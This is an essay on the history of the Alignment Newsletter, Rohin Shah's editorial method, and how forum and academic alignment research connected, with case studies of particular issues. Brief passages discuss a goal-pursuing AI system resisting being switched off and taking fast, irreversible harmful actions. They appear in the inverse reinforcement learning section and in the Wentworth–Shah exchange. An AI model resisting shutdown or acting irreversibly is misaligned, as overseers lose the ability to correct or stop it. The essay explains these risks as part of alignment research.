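# The Alignment Newsletter and the exchange between forum and academic AI alignment research, 2018–2022

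## Two literatures on AI alignment and a newsletter that covered both

The Alignment Newsletter was an email digest of research on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems try to do what their designers or users intend. Rohin Shah sent out the first public issue in April 2018, when he was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and the last known issue, number 173, in July 2022. The newsletter summarized both academic papers and articles from internet forums, and many of the summaries came with a signed opinion. People also read it on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two discussion sites where alignment researchers publish without formal review.

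The newsletter covered both forum and academic research, so it could have connected two groups that worked on the same problem but published in different places. It is harder to establish whether it did, and the answer depends on what the two groups were doing and why they could miss each other's work.

### What alignment research was around 2018

The field was small. In his *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), Shah estimated that even if most of its technical, strategy and policy researchers had subscribed, they would number only 100 to 200. Its boundaries were also unclear. A later academic survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), defines alignment broadly as any effort to make AI behaviour fit human intentions and values, but treats the boundaries as open to debate. Others define it more narrowly, by what the system is trying to do. Richard Ngo, whose case for AI risk Shah summarized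 in the newsletter in 2020, chose the narrow definition to set aside harm that AI systems cause through incompetence.

Shah surveyed two years of this work in *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, a talk from his sixth year as a doctoral student. Much of it concerned what he called the specification problem: engineers build AI systems as if they could state perfectly what they want, which they never can. Checking the result is hard too. Suppose someone trains an agent on a library of books to write a new novel, and it combines passages copied from five of them into something that reads well. To detect the plagiarism, the trainer would have to search thousands of volumes, so judging the novel would take far more work than producing it.

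One response from Berkeley was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a formal game between one person and one machine. Only the person knows the reward function, the rule that scores outcomes as good or bad, and cannot give it to the machine directly. The machine has to infer the rule and act on its best guess. Because it remains uncertain, it has reason to ask questions and to let the person switch it off, since an attempt to do so suggests that it has been doing a poor job. Shah also noted that solving such a game takes an enormous amount of computation, and that the method needs a good model of how people's preferences show up in their behaviour, which is itself a very hard problem.

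The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that leans towards mathematical theory, had a quite different programme, which it calls embedded agency. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards. The standard model treats the agent as separate from its environment, but real agents are part of the world they act on. Dropping this separation raises a set of interrelated philosophical problems.

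The Berkeley researchers published their game at a machine-learning conference in 2016, while Shah referred his readers to a series of Alignment Forum posts on embedded agency.

### Papers and posts

Alignment papers went through the same channels as other machine learning papers. Authors usually put a preprint on arXiv, a public server for research papers, and submitted it to a conference such as NeurIPS. For its 2018 meeting, NeurIPS took submissions in May, announced decisions in September and met in December. Anonymous reviewers judged each paper, which could be up to eight pages long, excluding references. Reviewers catch mistakes, but they also favour the kinds of contribution a conference already recognises, which in machine learning tend to be experiments or theorems.

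Authors could publish forum posts immediately. Readers could vote posts up or down and criticize them in public comments, which sometimes appeared the same day. A post could be three paragraphs long or part of a book-length series, and it could present a half-formed idea that no reviewer would have accepted. LessWrong began in 2009 as a site about human rationality and carried discussion of AI risk from early on. The Alignment Forum, whose posts also appear on LessWrong, opened during the newsletter's first year.

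The two groups also cited work differently. Academic papers end with bibliographies, which Google Scholar uses to connect papers with one another. Forum authors mostly use hyperlinks, which are quicker to make and follow but leave little trace in the academic record.

Vocabulary was also an obstacle. In an interview transcribed in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), the researcher Andrew Critch said that people worried about human extinction had used "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing it, because before 2018 it was hard to raise bad outcomes from AI at all. By 2020 this had become a problem. Critch had heard many people remark that self-driving car navigation "is not really AI safety", even though engineers in that field work to prevent crashes. Shah admitted in 2019 that he relied on jargon and intuitions that he did not explain, though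 he tried to keep his summaries accessible both to people in traditional AI and to people at MIRI.

So each group had a practical reason to miss the other's work. An academic looking for earlier work on an idea would search Google Scholar, which Shah recommended for academic ideas. For ideas from outside academia, he thought it was more useful to search the newsletter's database, a public spreadsheet of everything it had summarized. A doctoral student who searched only Google Scholar could review the literature carefully and still not learn that a forum author had worked through the same question.

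The opposite gap had to do with forum readers discussing what somebody has posted on the forum. One reader, commenting on Shah's retrospective, suggested that he create a separate link post (a short forum entry that points to an outside page) for each important paper not yet on the Alignment Forum, saying there was otherwise no natural place to comment. A paper could therefore be freely available on arXiv and still never come up among people who read mostly on the forum.

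### A count of both literatures

Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues (2022) tried to measure the field in *Researching Alignment Research*. They gathered alignment writing from many places and based their main analysis on the two largest sources that did not duplicate each other. As of 21 March 2022, these provided 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv, about three posts for every paper. Output had grown from under 20 articles a year to over 400. Most posts had one or a few authors, while some papers had larger teams.

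The team's own checks give some reason to doubt the three-to-one ratio. They had started with a bibliography from early 2020 and cautiously added papers by hand. Their first charts showed arXiv output falling in recent years, which they did not believe. To test this, they trained a classifier to distinguish alignment papers from the papers that alignment papers cite, ran it over arXiv's artificial-intelligence category, and added the papers that scored above 75 per cent. With those papers included, arXiv output rose steeply too, so the apparent decline had come from how they collected papers.

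To find out what the articles were about, they gave the title and abstract of each one to SPECTER, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that converts a scientific text into a list of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. An algorithm then sorted the articles into five clusters, and the team skimmed each cluster to name it:

- agent alignment, on systems that act in an environment;
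- tool alignment, on systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models;
- value alignment, on extracting human preferences and keeping AI systems from acting against them;
- AI governance, on the political, economic, military and ethical side;
- alignment foundations, the search for sound formal concepts, where work like embedded agency belongs.

On the resulting map, posts and papers shaded into one another. They were not spread evenly, though. Most of the work on foundations was on the forum, and applied work tended to go to arXiv. The foundations cluster held most of the field's seminal work, yet it lay apart from the work on agents and tools, and a few prolific people had written a large share of it. (The papers that the classifier added filled some of the gap between foundations and agents.)

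Forum posts and conference papers largely covered different subjects, so the two groups differed in more than where they published. A researcher on reward learning who never read the forum may have missed some relevant posts, but much of what he missed was mathematical philosophy that he would not have used anyway. Bringing an idea from one literature to the other usually meant moving from theory to application or back, and a summary can do only part of that work.

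Kirchner and colleagues acknowledged other weaknesses. Differences in format may have pushed posts and papers apart on the map for reasons unrelated to content. Counting articles gives more weight to questions that are easy to write about. The team did not measure length, jargon, or how often posts and papers cite each other, so the evidence for the differences that matter most for the newsletter comes from the testimony of people like Shah and Critch and from the known habits of the two venues. They also built the dataset partly from the newsletter's own lists, which makes it a poor independent check on what the newsletter noticed. Their figures describe the field as it stood in March 2022 and should not be used to describe alignment research today.

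### The newsletter and its editor

The newsletter came out of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which was founded in 2016 and had its headquarters in Berkeley, with branches at Michigan and Cornell (CHAI, 2020). According to CHAI's profile page, *Rohin Shah*, Shah began his doctorate in 2014 and worked on program synthesis, the automatic writing of software. He joined CHAI in his fourth year, after he became convinced that building safe, aligned AI was important. That year would have begun in the autumn of 2017, so he launched the newsletter within about a year of changing fields. In 2019 he told a reader that his opinions were growing more stable because he had started the newsletter while still new to the subject.

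The newsletter grew out of a CHAI seminar where someone suggested that members take turns finding new research papers and sending them round. Shah already had a system for finding papers and was summarizing them in his own notes, so he offered to do the whole job and to add a quick summary of each paper and advice on who should read it. He ran the newsletter inside CHAI for a little under two months, which puts the first internal issue in February 2018. On 9 April he sent the first public issue to himself and one test recipient. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) describes the newsletter more loosely as "incubated at CHAI during 2018".

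At first he wanted only to give technical safety researchers a weekly list of relevant reading and help them decide what to open. The newsletter came to join two literatures, which was not part of his stated plan, because he counted both papers and posts as relevant and because he was a doctoral student in a machine-learning department who also followed the forums.

Shah left that position during the newsletter's run. In mid-July 2020 CHAI (2020) announced that he had accepted a job as a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to begin after his doctorate. In issue 122 he told readers that he had just started there, and that anyone who had been taking his summaries of CHAI's work with a grain of salt should now do the same with DeepMind's. That issue advertises an application deadline of 22 November, so he moved between mid-July and late November 2020. Counting back 23 weekly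 issues from issue 145, published on 9 April 2021, dates issue 122 to the end of October 2020, or a little earlier if he skipped any weeks. By 1 January 2021, when CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation* (2021) appeared, he was on DeepMind's technical safety team.

On LessWrong, Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter*, lists every numbered issue. He published issues 1 to 121, about 70 per cent of the total, from Berkeley, and issues 122 to 173, about 30 per cent, from DeepMind. This division is based on when he mentioned the DeepMind job and could be off by an issue, since he may have started a few days earlier. The newsletter also slowed from 121 issues in roughly 130 weeks at Berkeley to 52 in roughly 90 weeks at DeepMind, or from nearly one a week to a little more than one a fortnight.

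The newsletter ended with issue 173 in July 2022. The blog post *Effects of scaling model parameters, but not number of tokens* (2022) quotes an excerpt of the issue with its LessWrong date, 20 July 2022. Robert Miles's audio edition followed a day later, and in 2026 it was still the newest episode listed in Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*. In issue 172, Shah had attributed the long gap before it to a lack of time and motivation, and said that he intended to go back to writing.

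One remaining question is whether ideas crossed in both directions, with forum readers taking up academic results and academics taking up forum ideas. A mixed table of contents cannot settle this, because the newsletter's readers could all have come from one side. Another question is whether the newsletter spread a shared set of terms or picked up terms that were already spreading without it. The order in which uses of a term appeared matters here, as does any evidence that a later author got the term from the newsletter rather than from the original paper or post.

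A simple comparison of the years before and after the newsletter stopped in July 2022 will give a misleading picture of what researchers lost. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and alignment soon drew far more money, attention and new researchers than it had when Shah was writing.

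## How the editor says each issue was made

Shah explained his method publicly at length in April 2019, again that August when he was looking for help, and twice in the spring of 2021. Together these accounts describe how an article got from where he found it to the email sent to readers. He was describing his own project, so the accounts may be biased, and he recognized this. In the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, after listing the things he thought he had done right, he added that he was surely rationalizing some of them with hindsight.

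### Finding and choosing

In April 2019 Shah was getting his material from other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a website that searches arXiv and recommends papers from it. Arxiv Sanity had been his main source of academic work, but it had more or less stopped working for him, and he could not tell why. Twitter had got worse and kept showing him controversial posts that he tried not to click on. When he asked his readers for other ideas, one suggested a Twitter list of people who post about relevant papers, and he thought he might try it. Failing that, he said, he might summarize academic papers that interested him even if they were not recent.

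These problems were mostly on the academic side. On the forum side he had too much to read, because the launch of the Alignment Forum had greatly increased the amount of writing he wanted to cover. Other people also suggested some articles. The summary database has a column for whoever suggested an item, and it credits someone named Xuan with suggesting a study in which researchers altered pictures of faces until monkeys misclassified them.

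Shah first wrote down how he chose articles in 2021, in issue 149, after a couple of readers asked him to. He described his current practice and did not promise to stick to it. An article had to present something conceptually new that the newsletter had not already sent, with decent evidence that it was true, useful or worth considering. This ruled out most replications, though he could imagine sending one if he had doubted the original result. He also looked for a plausible way the new knowledge might help an alignment researcher. General progress in machine learning qualified because he thought a good picture of how the technology develops should be very useful for alignment work.

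At first only a few subfields seemed relevant to the editor, above all reward learning (methods for inferring people's preferences from their behaviour or feedback), and he tried to cover most of the good work in them. As he learned more, he became interested in many more subfields and could no longer keep up. By 2021 he was relying on quick intuitive judgements and leaving out many good and relevant articles, although he still tried to include almost every good new paper or post that discussed alignment directly. This exception probably favoured the forums, because most Alignment Forum posts discuss alignment directly, whereas a conference paper on image classifiers, for example, may be relevant to alignment without mentioning it.

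Highlights had to pass a separate test of whether most technical alignment researchers would find the article useful to read. Shah said this did not measure quality or importance. He gave the example of a paper on the practical tricks of training systems from human feedback, which could be very important but not become a highlight because many researchers do not work with such systems.

### Writing the summary and the opinion

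Issue 149 also includes Shah's rules for the two parts of an entry. He wrote summaries that the authors would agree with, and in the opinions he said what he believed himself, whether or not the authors did.

Shah's own views also affected the summaries, because he usually left out claims he thought were wrong. If such a claim was central to the article, he kept it and typically said in the opinion that he disagreed. Sometimes he didn't mention his disagreement, for instance when he had already raised the objection in an earlier issue or when explaining it would take too long. So readers could not tell which minor claims he had dropped, and sometimes could not tell that he rejected a central one.

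To avoid misrepresenting people, Shah often showed authors his drafts, and they were usually happy with them apart from a few specific complaints. For forum posts, he could leave his planned summary as a comment under the post. When he did this on a post by John Wentworth about the difficulty of translating between human concepts and those an AI system uses, Wentworth pointed him to an argument that the problem remains even if the system does not rely on detailed low-level simulations. Shah replied that he agreed, that he had meant the simulations only as an example, and that he had reworded the sentence to make this clear. In November 2021 he sent Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, his drafts about a long discussion between them and asked them to check that he had not misrepresented either. He said a conversation is a lot harder to summarize accurately than a post or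 a paper.

In the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah wrote that the opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature. He argued that many authors care more about looking impressive than about conveying facts, and that even those who only want the truth write up the ideas they think are important, so what they publish leans towards optimism. A researcher who did not do the work can put the result in context, which helps readers outside the subfield judge how much it matters. He acknowledged that his summaries of his own posts lacked this outside view, and he had no easy solution. He also credited strong opinions with some of the success of two other newsletters, Import AI and ChinAI. He wished he had studied Import AI closely before he began, since it took him a couple of months to discover the value of opinions and detailed summaries himself.

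The argument is good as far as bias goes, but an outsider also knows less. Shah guessed that a negative impression of a paper would improve about nine times in ten once he had talked to its authors, which is one reason he kept strong criticism out of the public newsletter.

### The database and the script

Shah asked readers to think of him as someone who maintained a giant spreadsheet of alignment papers and incidentally sent out a list of the changes every week. He had built a private version before the first public issue, to replace a Google document where he tracked his reading, and had written a script that generated the email from the spreadsheet.

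Each row of the spreadsheet holds one article, with columns for its category, title, authors, year and place of publication, whether it was a highlight, the summary, the summarizer's name, the opinion, and any prerequisite reading. Shah sorted the rows by subject, whatever their source, so a paper published by Springer sits among Alignment Forum posts under agent foundations. In the emails, he put the highlights first and then grouped the other items by subject, under headings such as "Learning human intent" and "Deep learning".

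The script also caught mistakes, stopping with an error if a row had an opinion but no summary or if it did not recognize the summarizer's name. It produced two versions of each issue, a public one and one for CHAI that kept the strong criticism. When Ngo started to write summaries, Shah only had to add a column and change a few lines of code. Later he added a tag that turned any mention of an earlier article into a link to its entry, and was a little embarrassed that he had copied such links by hand for so long.

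The newsletter's handling of *Natural Adversarial Examples*, a 2019 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, shows several of these stages. The paper introduced a set of unaltered photographs that standard image classifiers get wrong, such as a dragonfly on a yellow plastic shovel that a classifier labelled a banana. By August 2019 Shah had a backlog of over 100 articles that he would probably have wanted to send out. In *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter*, Shah (2019) listed this paper among six that applicants could summarize as a trial. Hendrycks also wrote for the newsletter, but Flo Dorner wrote the summary. Dorner thought the results might convince people who had dismissed earlier evidence because it relied on artificially altered images. Shah added a second opinion below the summary, saying he was particularly excited about the dataset because it came much closer to a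 real-world test.

The entry went out in issue 64. The publisher's remaining work at that point was to assemble the finished texts, send them out for proofreading, correct typos and update the database. Shah had been spending about half an hour per issue on this. By late September, CHAI reported, Georg Arndt had taken over the job.

Shah consulted the database a couple of times a week, often to recall what he had thought of something he had read long before. He advised readers who came across an interesting new paper to search for its title there before deciding whether to read it. The database also contained a few articles that he never sent out in the emails.

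### From helping people choose to replacing the original

By his fourth internal CHAI email, Shah had realized he could not summarize everything he found, so he began sending some links without summaries. He later stopped because hardly anyone seemed to click on them.

At first the summaries only had to help researchers decide what to read, but they grew longer. Shah said he did not know exactly why. By April 2019 he wanted the longer summaries to be informative enough that only people who needed to understand the results in depth would have to read the original. For papers, he often aimed to tell the reader more than the abstract, introduction and conclusion would.

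Two years later he called the two kinds "advertisements" and "explanations". An advertisement states the problem and the results without really explaining how the authors got there, and it helps the reader decide whether to read the article. An explanation also gives the key insights behind the results, with examples and without unexplained jargon, so that the reader can learn them without reading the article. He believed he had moved towards explanations and was covering fewer articles at greater length.

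Shah's explanation in issue 149 is typical. Zhangjie Cao, Minae Kwon and colleagues had written about retraining robots for tasks in a different "homotopy class", a term from topology that would put off most readers. Shah began with a robot that passes a person on the right. Its path can't be shifted to the left little by little, because at some point it would run into the person. Retraining also works by small adjustments, so it can get stuck in the same way. To get around this, Cao and colleagues first trained the robot in a simulation without the penalty for crashing, then brought the penalty back gradually.

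The longest explanations took up a whole issue. Shah devoted issue 121 to a forecast, based on biological anchors, of when transformative AI might arrive, and issue 127 to Cartesian frames, a formal way of dividing the world into an agent and its environment.

The change made his habit of leaving out claims he thought were wrong more serious. Readers who follow an advertisement to the paper will find those claims there, but readers who rely on the explanation never see them and have no reason to suspect they exist.

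### The reader he had in mind

Shah wrote mostly for technical safety researchers, including people in traditional AI and people at MIRI. He called the newsletter "technical and insider-y" and doubted that people who found it through publicity would be technical or insiders.

These groups already had some contact in Berkeley. MIRI's *March 2018 Newsletter* (2018), published about two weeks before Shah's first public issue, announced that Andrew Critch had become CHAI's first research scientist. Critch had been on leave from MIRI to help launch CHAI, and he would continue to advise MIRI. But Shah's readers trained in machine learning and those trained in MIRI's kind of theory took different things for granted, so a summary that relied on either group's shorthand would confuse the other.

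### The gaps he admitted

Shah wanted the database to be a fairly comprehensive record of work on AI safety, but said in 2019 that it was not. He often left out good work on agent foundations, the theoretical study of what an agent is and how an ideal one would reason and make decisions, because he found it hard to understand. The database reflects this, with many 2018 posts in that category listed by title and author but not summarized. When Shah did write an opinion, he sometimes declined to judge the work. He began one opinion with "I am confused." In another, he said a result about agents trying to coordinate was cool, but that he would not speculate on its relevance to alignment because this was not his area.

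Most work on foundations appeared on the forums, so this was a serious gap in what academics could learn from him about forum research. The gap narrowed later, when, besides the issue on Cartesian frames, he devoted issue 163 to finite factored sets, a theory of how to infer cause and effect without fixing in advance which features of the world to consider.

The database also had nothing from before 2018. A student who used it for a literature review would have missed the Berkeley researchers' own 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. When a reader asked for an overview of each year's most important papers, Shah suggested taking the best ones from the annual AI alignment literature review and looking up his summaries of them. He thought this would also show the reader somebody else's view of what mattered, perhaps including an agent-foundations paper that he had not summarized.

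By 2021, he said, he had become more opinionated about what alignment researchers needed to know and was choosing articles partly by how well they agreed with his own understanding of the subject. He thought other researchers would probably pick quite a different set, "especially when choosing what academic articles to include". He told readers that the newsletter was no longer as good an overview of the field as it had been, and that they should not treat it as an evaluation of anyone's work.

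Shah wrote in August 2019 that he had developed idiosyncratic beliefs and had become worse at reading posts from the author's point of view. He thought he would now do worse on an Ideological Turing Test, which measures whether someone can state an opposing position well enough to pass as a supporter. He hoped that more writers would bring in a wider range of opinions, but by April 2021 he was again writing most of the content himself. As a result, academic research reached the newsletter's forum readers largely as he had selected and interpreted it.

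Shah is a reliable source on how he worked and what he was trying to do, and the database supports him on several points, but he could not observe what readers did with the newsletter. In the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, he said the benefit he cared about most was technical researchers learning more about areas outside their own subfield. He thought it "entirely possible" that the newsletter did not achieve this at all, and he was no more certain two years later.

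## What the issues summarized from papers and from forums

The issues by Shah and his contributors are still online, so anyone can quickly count the items from each source. Comparing a few summaries with the originals to see what changed takes longer but is more informative.

### Where the items came from

The count below covers four of the Alignment Newsletter's 173 issues: 77 (December 2019), 94 (April 2020), 127 (December 2020) and 134 (January 2021). The months are estimates, counted back from issue 145. The sample is very small and includes nothing from 2018 or 2022. It is also not random, since each issue opens with an item discussed in detail below. Two of these items are forum writing and two are academic research.

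| Year | Issues | Papers | Forum posts | Lab or personal blogs | Other | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 77 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| 2020 | 94, 127 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2021 | 134 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| All | 4 issues | 11 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 26 |

Some of these placements are judgement calls based on titles and wording. All three blog items in issue 77 explain academic research, including Facebook's work on small subnetworks that train as well as the full network. The blog item in issue 94, Asya Bergal's list of lessons from interviews by the research group AI Impacts, could equally count as a forum post. The two "other" items announce a safety camp in Toronto and Oxford scholarships.

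Excluding the announcements, 14 items were academic and 9 or 10 came from forums. Kirchner and colleagues later counted about three forum posts for every paper in the alignment literature, so Shah's mix leaned much further towards academia than the field's output did. Several of the academic items were general machine-learning news rather than alignment research, which partly explains the difference.

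Four issues are too few to tell whether the mix of papers and forum posts shifted over the years, and the drop to one forum post in 2021 comes from a single issue. The question could be answered from the summary database.

The issue titles show a change of subject. From issue 54 on, Shah named one of the main items in almost every title. About five of the 81 titles from then up to issue 134 concern language models or the effects of scaling up, compared with about a dozen of the last 39, on topics such as GPT-3, scaling laws and models that write code. Both papers and posts covered those topics, so the titles are weak evidence of whether the summarized items came from papers or forums.

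Some items are also hard to classify by origin. Issue 94 summarizes a forum post by someone writing as Sublation, which in turn summarizes two academic papers on why scientists share results. The table counts this as a forum item, though the ideas came from academics. In one of the models, research groups race to a discovery and the winner takes all the credit. Sharing everything speeds up every group without changing anyone's chance of winning, so it beats sharing nothing. But if sharing helps some groups more than others, a group whose chances would fall prefers secrecy. Shah suggested that AI developers may therefore be willing to share safety research while hiding work that makes their systems more capable.

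### Issue 94: alignment as translation

In *Alignment as Translation* (2020), John Wentworth starts from the economic trend that computing power and information keep getting cheaper, and supposes that both become free. Software would then have a perfect, microscopically detailed model of the physical world, but people would still find it hard to get much use out of it because they do not think in molecules. The software could predict every movement of the air when somebody says "cat" without connecting the sound to an animal. Somebody has to translate what people want into the terms the software works in, and Wentworth thinks this is the central problem of alignment.

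He then goes through ways of doing it, using the analogy of turning English into Korean:

- People can translate by hand, as programmers do now, which is slow and full of errors.
- Better tools might help, like a dictionary and a grammar checker, but someone would first have to define a thing like "tree" in terms of low-level measurements.
- The software could learn from examples, as machine-learning systems do. This is like pointing at trees and saying "tree" to Korean speakers who have no idea that they are supposed to be learning a language.
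- Rewards could replace instructions, so that the Korean speakers get paid whenever they happen to translate correctly. Then somebody has to be able to tell a correct translation from a wrong one.
- The AI could do the translating. In that case people need to get only one sentence across, "please learn this language", and examples can do the rest. But the AI cannot help with that sentence, because it does not yet know that anyone wants a translation.

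Shah's summary is about 170 words long. It keeps the all-knowing software, the need for an interface and the chicken-and-egg problem of the first translation. It leaves out the argument from falling prices, the Korean analogy and the specific approaches, saying only that there were a few and that none solved the problem. Wentworth endorsed the draft and said that it captured the key ideas.

That is fair for a reader who already thinks in these terms, but a machine-learning researcher lost the most useful part, which was Wentworth's reasons for doubting that learning from examples or learning from rewards would be enough. Such a researcher works on these methods and would want to dispute those reasons. The rewording that came out of the exchange with Wentworth added that the AI system's abstractions could be "very alien to us", which made one sentence more accurate but no easier for a newcomer.

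In an opinion of about 70 words, he wrote that he liked the view but was not sure translation was the central problem. If bad translation were the main source of risk, he would give the system an off switch or an undo button. He wrote that this would not work because the AI is optimizing something. He did not explain that a system pursuing a goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. Forum readers had seen this argument many times, but a reader from a machine-learning department might well have wondered why optimization, which is how all neural networks are trained, would stop an off switch from working.

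The longer argument was in the comments under the post. Wentworth answered that a system need not pursue a goal to be dangerous. A badly translated request is enough to cause harm if the system can make large, irreversible changes faster than anyone can react, for instance by designing and printing a virus. Shah thought that making the system slow and its actions reversible would remove about 95 per cent of the problems. Wentworth expected most of the value, and most of the risk, to lie in the rare cases that remained.

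Shah replied that people could use the mostly working system to help design a better one, and repeat. Wentworth compared this to using a dictionary that is 95 per cent accurate to ask a Korean-speaking friend for help. If the dictionary gets that request wrong, the user cannot find out from it. Shah said people could unplug the system and start again. Wentworth pointed out that testing would seldom reveal the rare failures, and that repeated improvements might bring diminishing gains without ever fixing those failures. Shah's intuition was that this would not happen, but he admitted he had no good arguments for it.

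Subscribers got a link to this discussion. Those who didn't follow it saw Shah's objection and none of Wentworth's replies.

### Issue 127: Cartesian frames

The other forum item, a series of posts by MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant, is much more abstract and belongs to the embedded agency programme. In the opening post, *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), he defines a frame over a set W of possible worlds as a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that takes an option a from A and an option e from E and returns the resulting world, a·e. People can draw many frames over the same worlds, depending on which part they regard as the agent.

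A finite frame is just a table. Garrabrant's main example is an agent deciding about an umbrella, while the environment decides the weather:

| Agent's option | Environment: rain | Environment: sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |
| Never carry | no umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |
| Carry only if it rains | umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |
| Carry only if it is sunny | no umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |

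An agent controls a property of the world if it has one option that makes the property true and another that makes it false, whatever the environment does. Here the agent controls whether it has an umbrella. An agent observes a property if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of following the first when the property holds and the second when it does not. With all four rows, the agent observes the rain. If its only options were to always carry the umbrella or never carry it, the agent would not observe the rain, because it could not make its behaviour depend on the weather.

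Garrabrant's first theorem is that no agent can both control and observe the same property, as long as the environment has at least one option. Suppose an agent could both control and observe whether it had an umbrella. It would then need an option meaning "if I have an umbrella, act as I do when I never carry one; if I do not, act as I do when I always carry one". No such option can exist, because any world it produced would contradict itself. It follows that an agent with complete control over the world observes nothing, while a bystander with no choices observes everything. Garrabrant acknowledges that this is counterintuitive, but replies that in a theory made entirely of choices, an "input" can only mean something the agent can condition its choices on.

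Shah wrote about 3,000 words on the series, and almost all of the work was translating it into plain language. Garrabrant's "morphisms" became "interfaces", his "multiplicative subagents" became members of a team, and his "additive subagents" became alternatives that a supervisor picks from. Shah put the original terms in brackets at the end of the relevant sections so readers could find them in the posts. He used the atmosphere as his first example because nobody thinks of it as an agent, so readers have to look at the rule. His later examples were two people with a big red button and somebody choosing between cooking and eating out.

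He represents time as a sequence of frames, because a single frame has no built-in notion of time. In a game of chess where Alice plays white, Bob's first move is not observable in Alice's frame, because her own first move cannot depend on it. Redrawing the frame so that her first move belongs to the environment makes Bob's first move observable for the rest of her decisions. Repeating this for each move gives a sequence of frames in which the agent controls less and observes more at every step.

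Near the start, he also warned readers trained in machine learning not to expect a result about how to find agents inside a neural network. For the same readers, he explained observing by comparison with a network. If the network "chooses" its parameters, it can make its outputs depend on its inputs in any way, and in that sense it observes the inputs.

But Shah also cut the connections to existing academic work. Garrabrant says that his frames are, mathematically, exactly Chu spaces, which mathematicians had already studied, and that his operations closely resemble those of linear logic. He also compares a frame to the normal form of a game, the table of strategies and payoffs familiar to economists, with worlds in place of payoffs. Shah mentions only that the series uses a lot of category theory. One sentence about Chu spaces would have been more useful than another example about Alice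 to an academic who wanted to know whether any of this was new or where to look it up.

In his opinion on Cartesian frames, Shah wrote that people in AI safety had long discussed where to draw the line around an agent, but that nobody had produced a nice formalization until this series. He judges foundational theory by whether its main results can be explained without difficult notation, and he thought the series did very well because he could reconstruct many of the arguments despite mostly not having read the proofs. He left out Garrabrant's general definition of a subagent because he found it too unintuitive. Shah did not explain how a machine-learning researcher could use Cartesian frames, and it's not clear that they had a practical use.

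### Issue 77: double descent

According to textbook statistics, a model can be too flexible. As it gains parameters, its error on new data first falls, because it captures more of the real pattern, and then rises, because it also starts to fit the noise. But people who train neural networks have mostly found that bigger models do better. *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off* (Belkin and colleagues, 2019) shows both patterns in a single curve. Error falls, rises to a peak around the point where the model can only just fit its training data exactly, and then falls again.

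The best explanation of the peak in issue 77 is a small example in Shah's entry on a paper by Preetum Nakkiran. The true rule in the example is to add two numbers, so the correct weights are 1 and 1. The two training points are noisy. The input (−1, 3) is labeled 3 instead of 2, and (0, 1) is labeled 0 instead of 1. The only weights that fit both points are −3 and 0, which predict −3 for the input (1, 1) when the answer is 2.

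Without the point (0, 1), infinitely many pairs of weights fit the remaining point. Gradient descent, the standard training method, finds the smallest pair if it starts from zero, which here is −0.3 and 0.9. The prediction for (1, 1) becomes 0.6, which is still wrong but much closer, with half the data. The model could fit the noise in only one way when it had both points, and removing one allowed a fit that distorted the prediction less.

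The issue opened with a blog post in which Nakkiran and colleagues showed the same pattern in neural networks when they made the networks wider, trained them for longer, or varied the amount of data. More data can therefore sometimes make a model worse. Shah noted that most of the results depended on randomly mislabelling 10 or 20 per cent of the training examples, and that the peak was quite small otherwise.

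Shah then told his readers that he had been wrong to dismiss the paper by Belkin and colleagues when he read it months earlier, though he still thought its experiments were weak. Two of them changed the training method exactly where the curve turns, for example by switching from a single decision tree to a group of trees, which helps in any case. In the neural-network experiment, smaller networks started from the previous network's weights, while larger ones started afresh. Near the peak, this reuse cut test accuracy from about 85 per cent to about 80. Yet double descent was real, and Shah wondered how the machine-learning community had correctly taken up an idea he had rejected. He offered a guess at the cause but said it did not explain the effect of longer training.

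The issue also included a post for forum readers, *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"*, by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Training tends to find some models rather than others that fit the data equally well, a tendency researchers call an inductive bias. Hubinger argued that double descent shows how strongly these biases affect the result of training, even after a network fits its training data perfectly, so alignment researchers should want to know what kinds of system the biases favour. Shah agreed that networks have strong biases but doubted that the finding would extend to powerful AI systems. He expected those systems to have far more data than they could fit, as the largest GPT-2 language model already did, whereas double descent had turned up in networks big enough to memorize all their training data.

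Hubinger published his post on the day the paper came out and included a history of the earlier research, so the academic result reached the forum without the newsletter's help. Shah added a second, more sceptical reading and put the original papers next to the forum commentary. Because the subject was so far from the forum's usual interests, even this small contribution made up a good share of the coverage. The AI Alignment Forum's *Double Descent* tag page lists five posts, two of which are newsletter issues.

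Shah mentioned ResNets, epochs, L2 norms and random Fourier features without explaining them. A forum reader with a background in philosophy or decision theory could probably follow how his view changed, but not much of the evidence that changed it.

### Issue 134: underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues also start from the fact that many models can fit the data equally well, and ask what happens when conditions change. Developers normally test a model on examples held back from its training data. If many different models would pass that test, training picks one of them more or less arbitrarily, and the test cannot show whether that one will work in a hospital.

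Shah kept their example of an epidemic. The standard model divides people into susceptible, infected and recovered. At the start, cases grow at the rate of transmission minus the rate of recovery. With made-up numbers, an infection that passes on at 0.5 a day and lasts four days grows at 0.25 a day, as does one that passes on at 0.35 a day and lasts ten days. Nobody could distinguish the two from early case counts alone. Left unchecked, the four-day infection would eventually reach about 80 per cent of the population and the ten-day one about 97 per cent.

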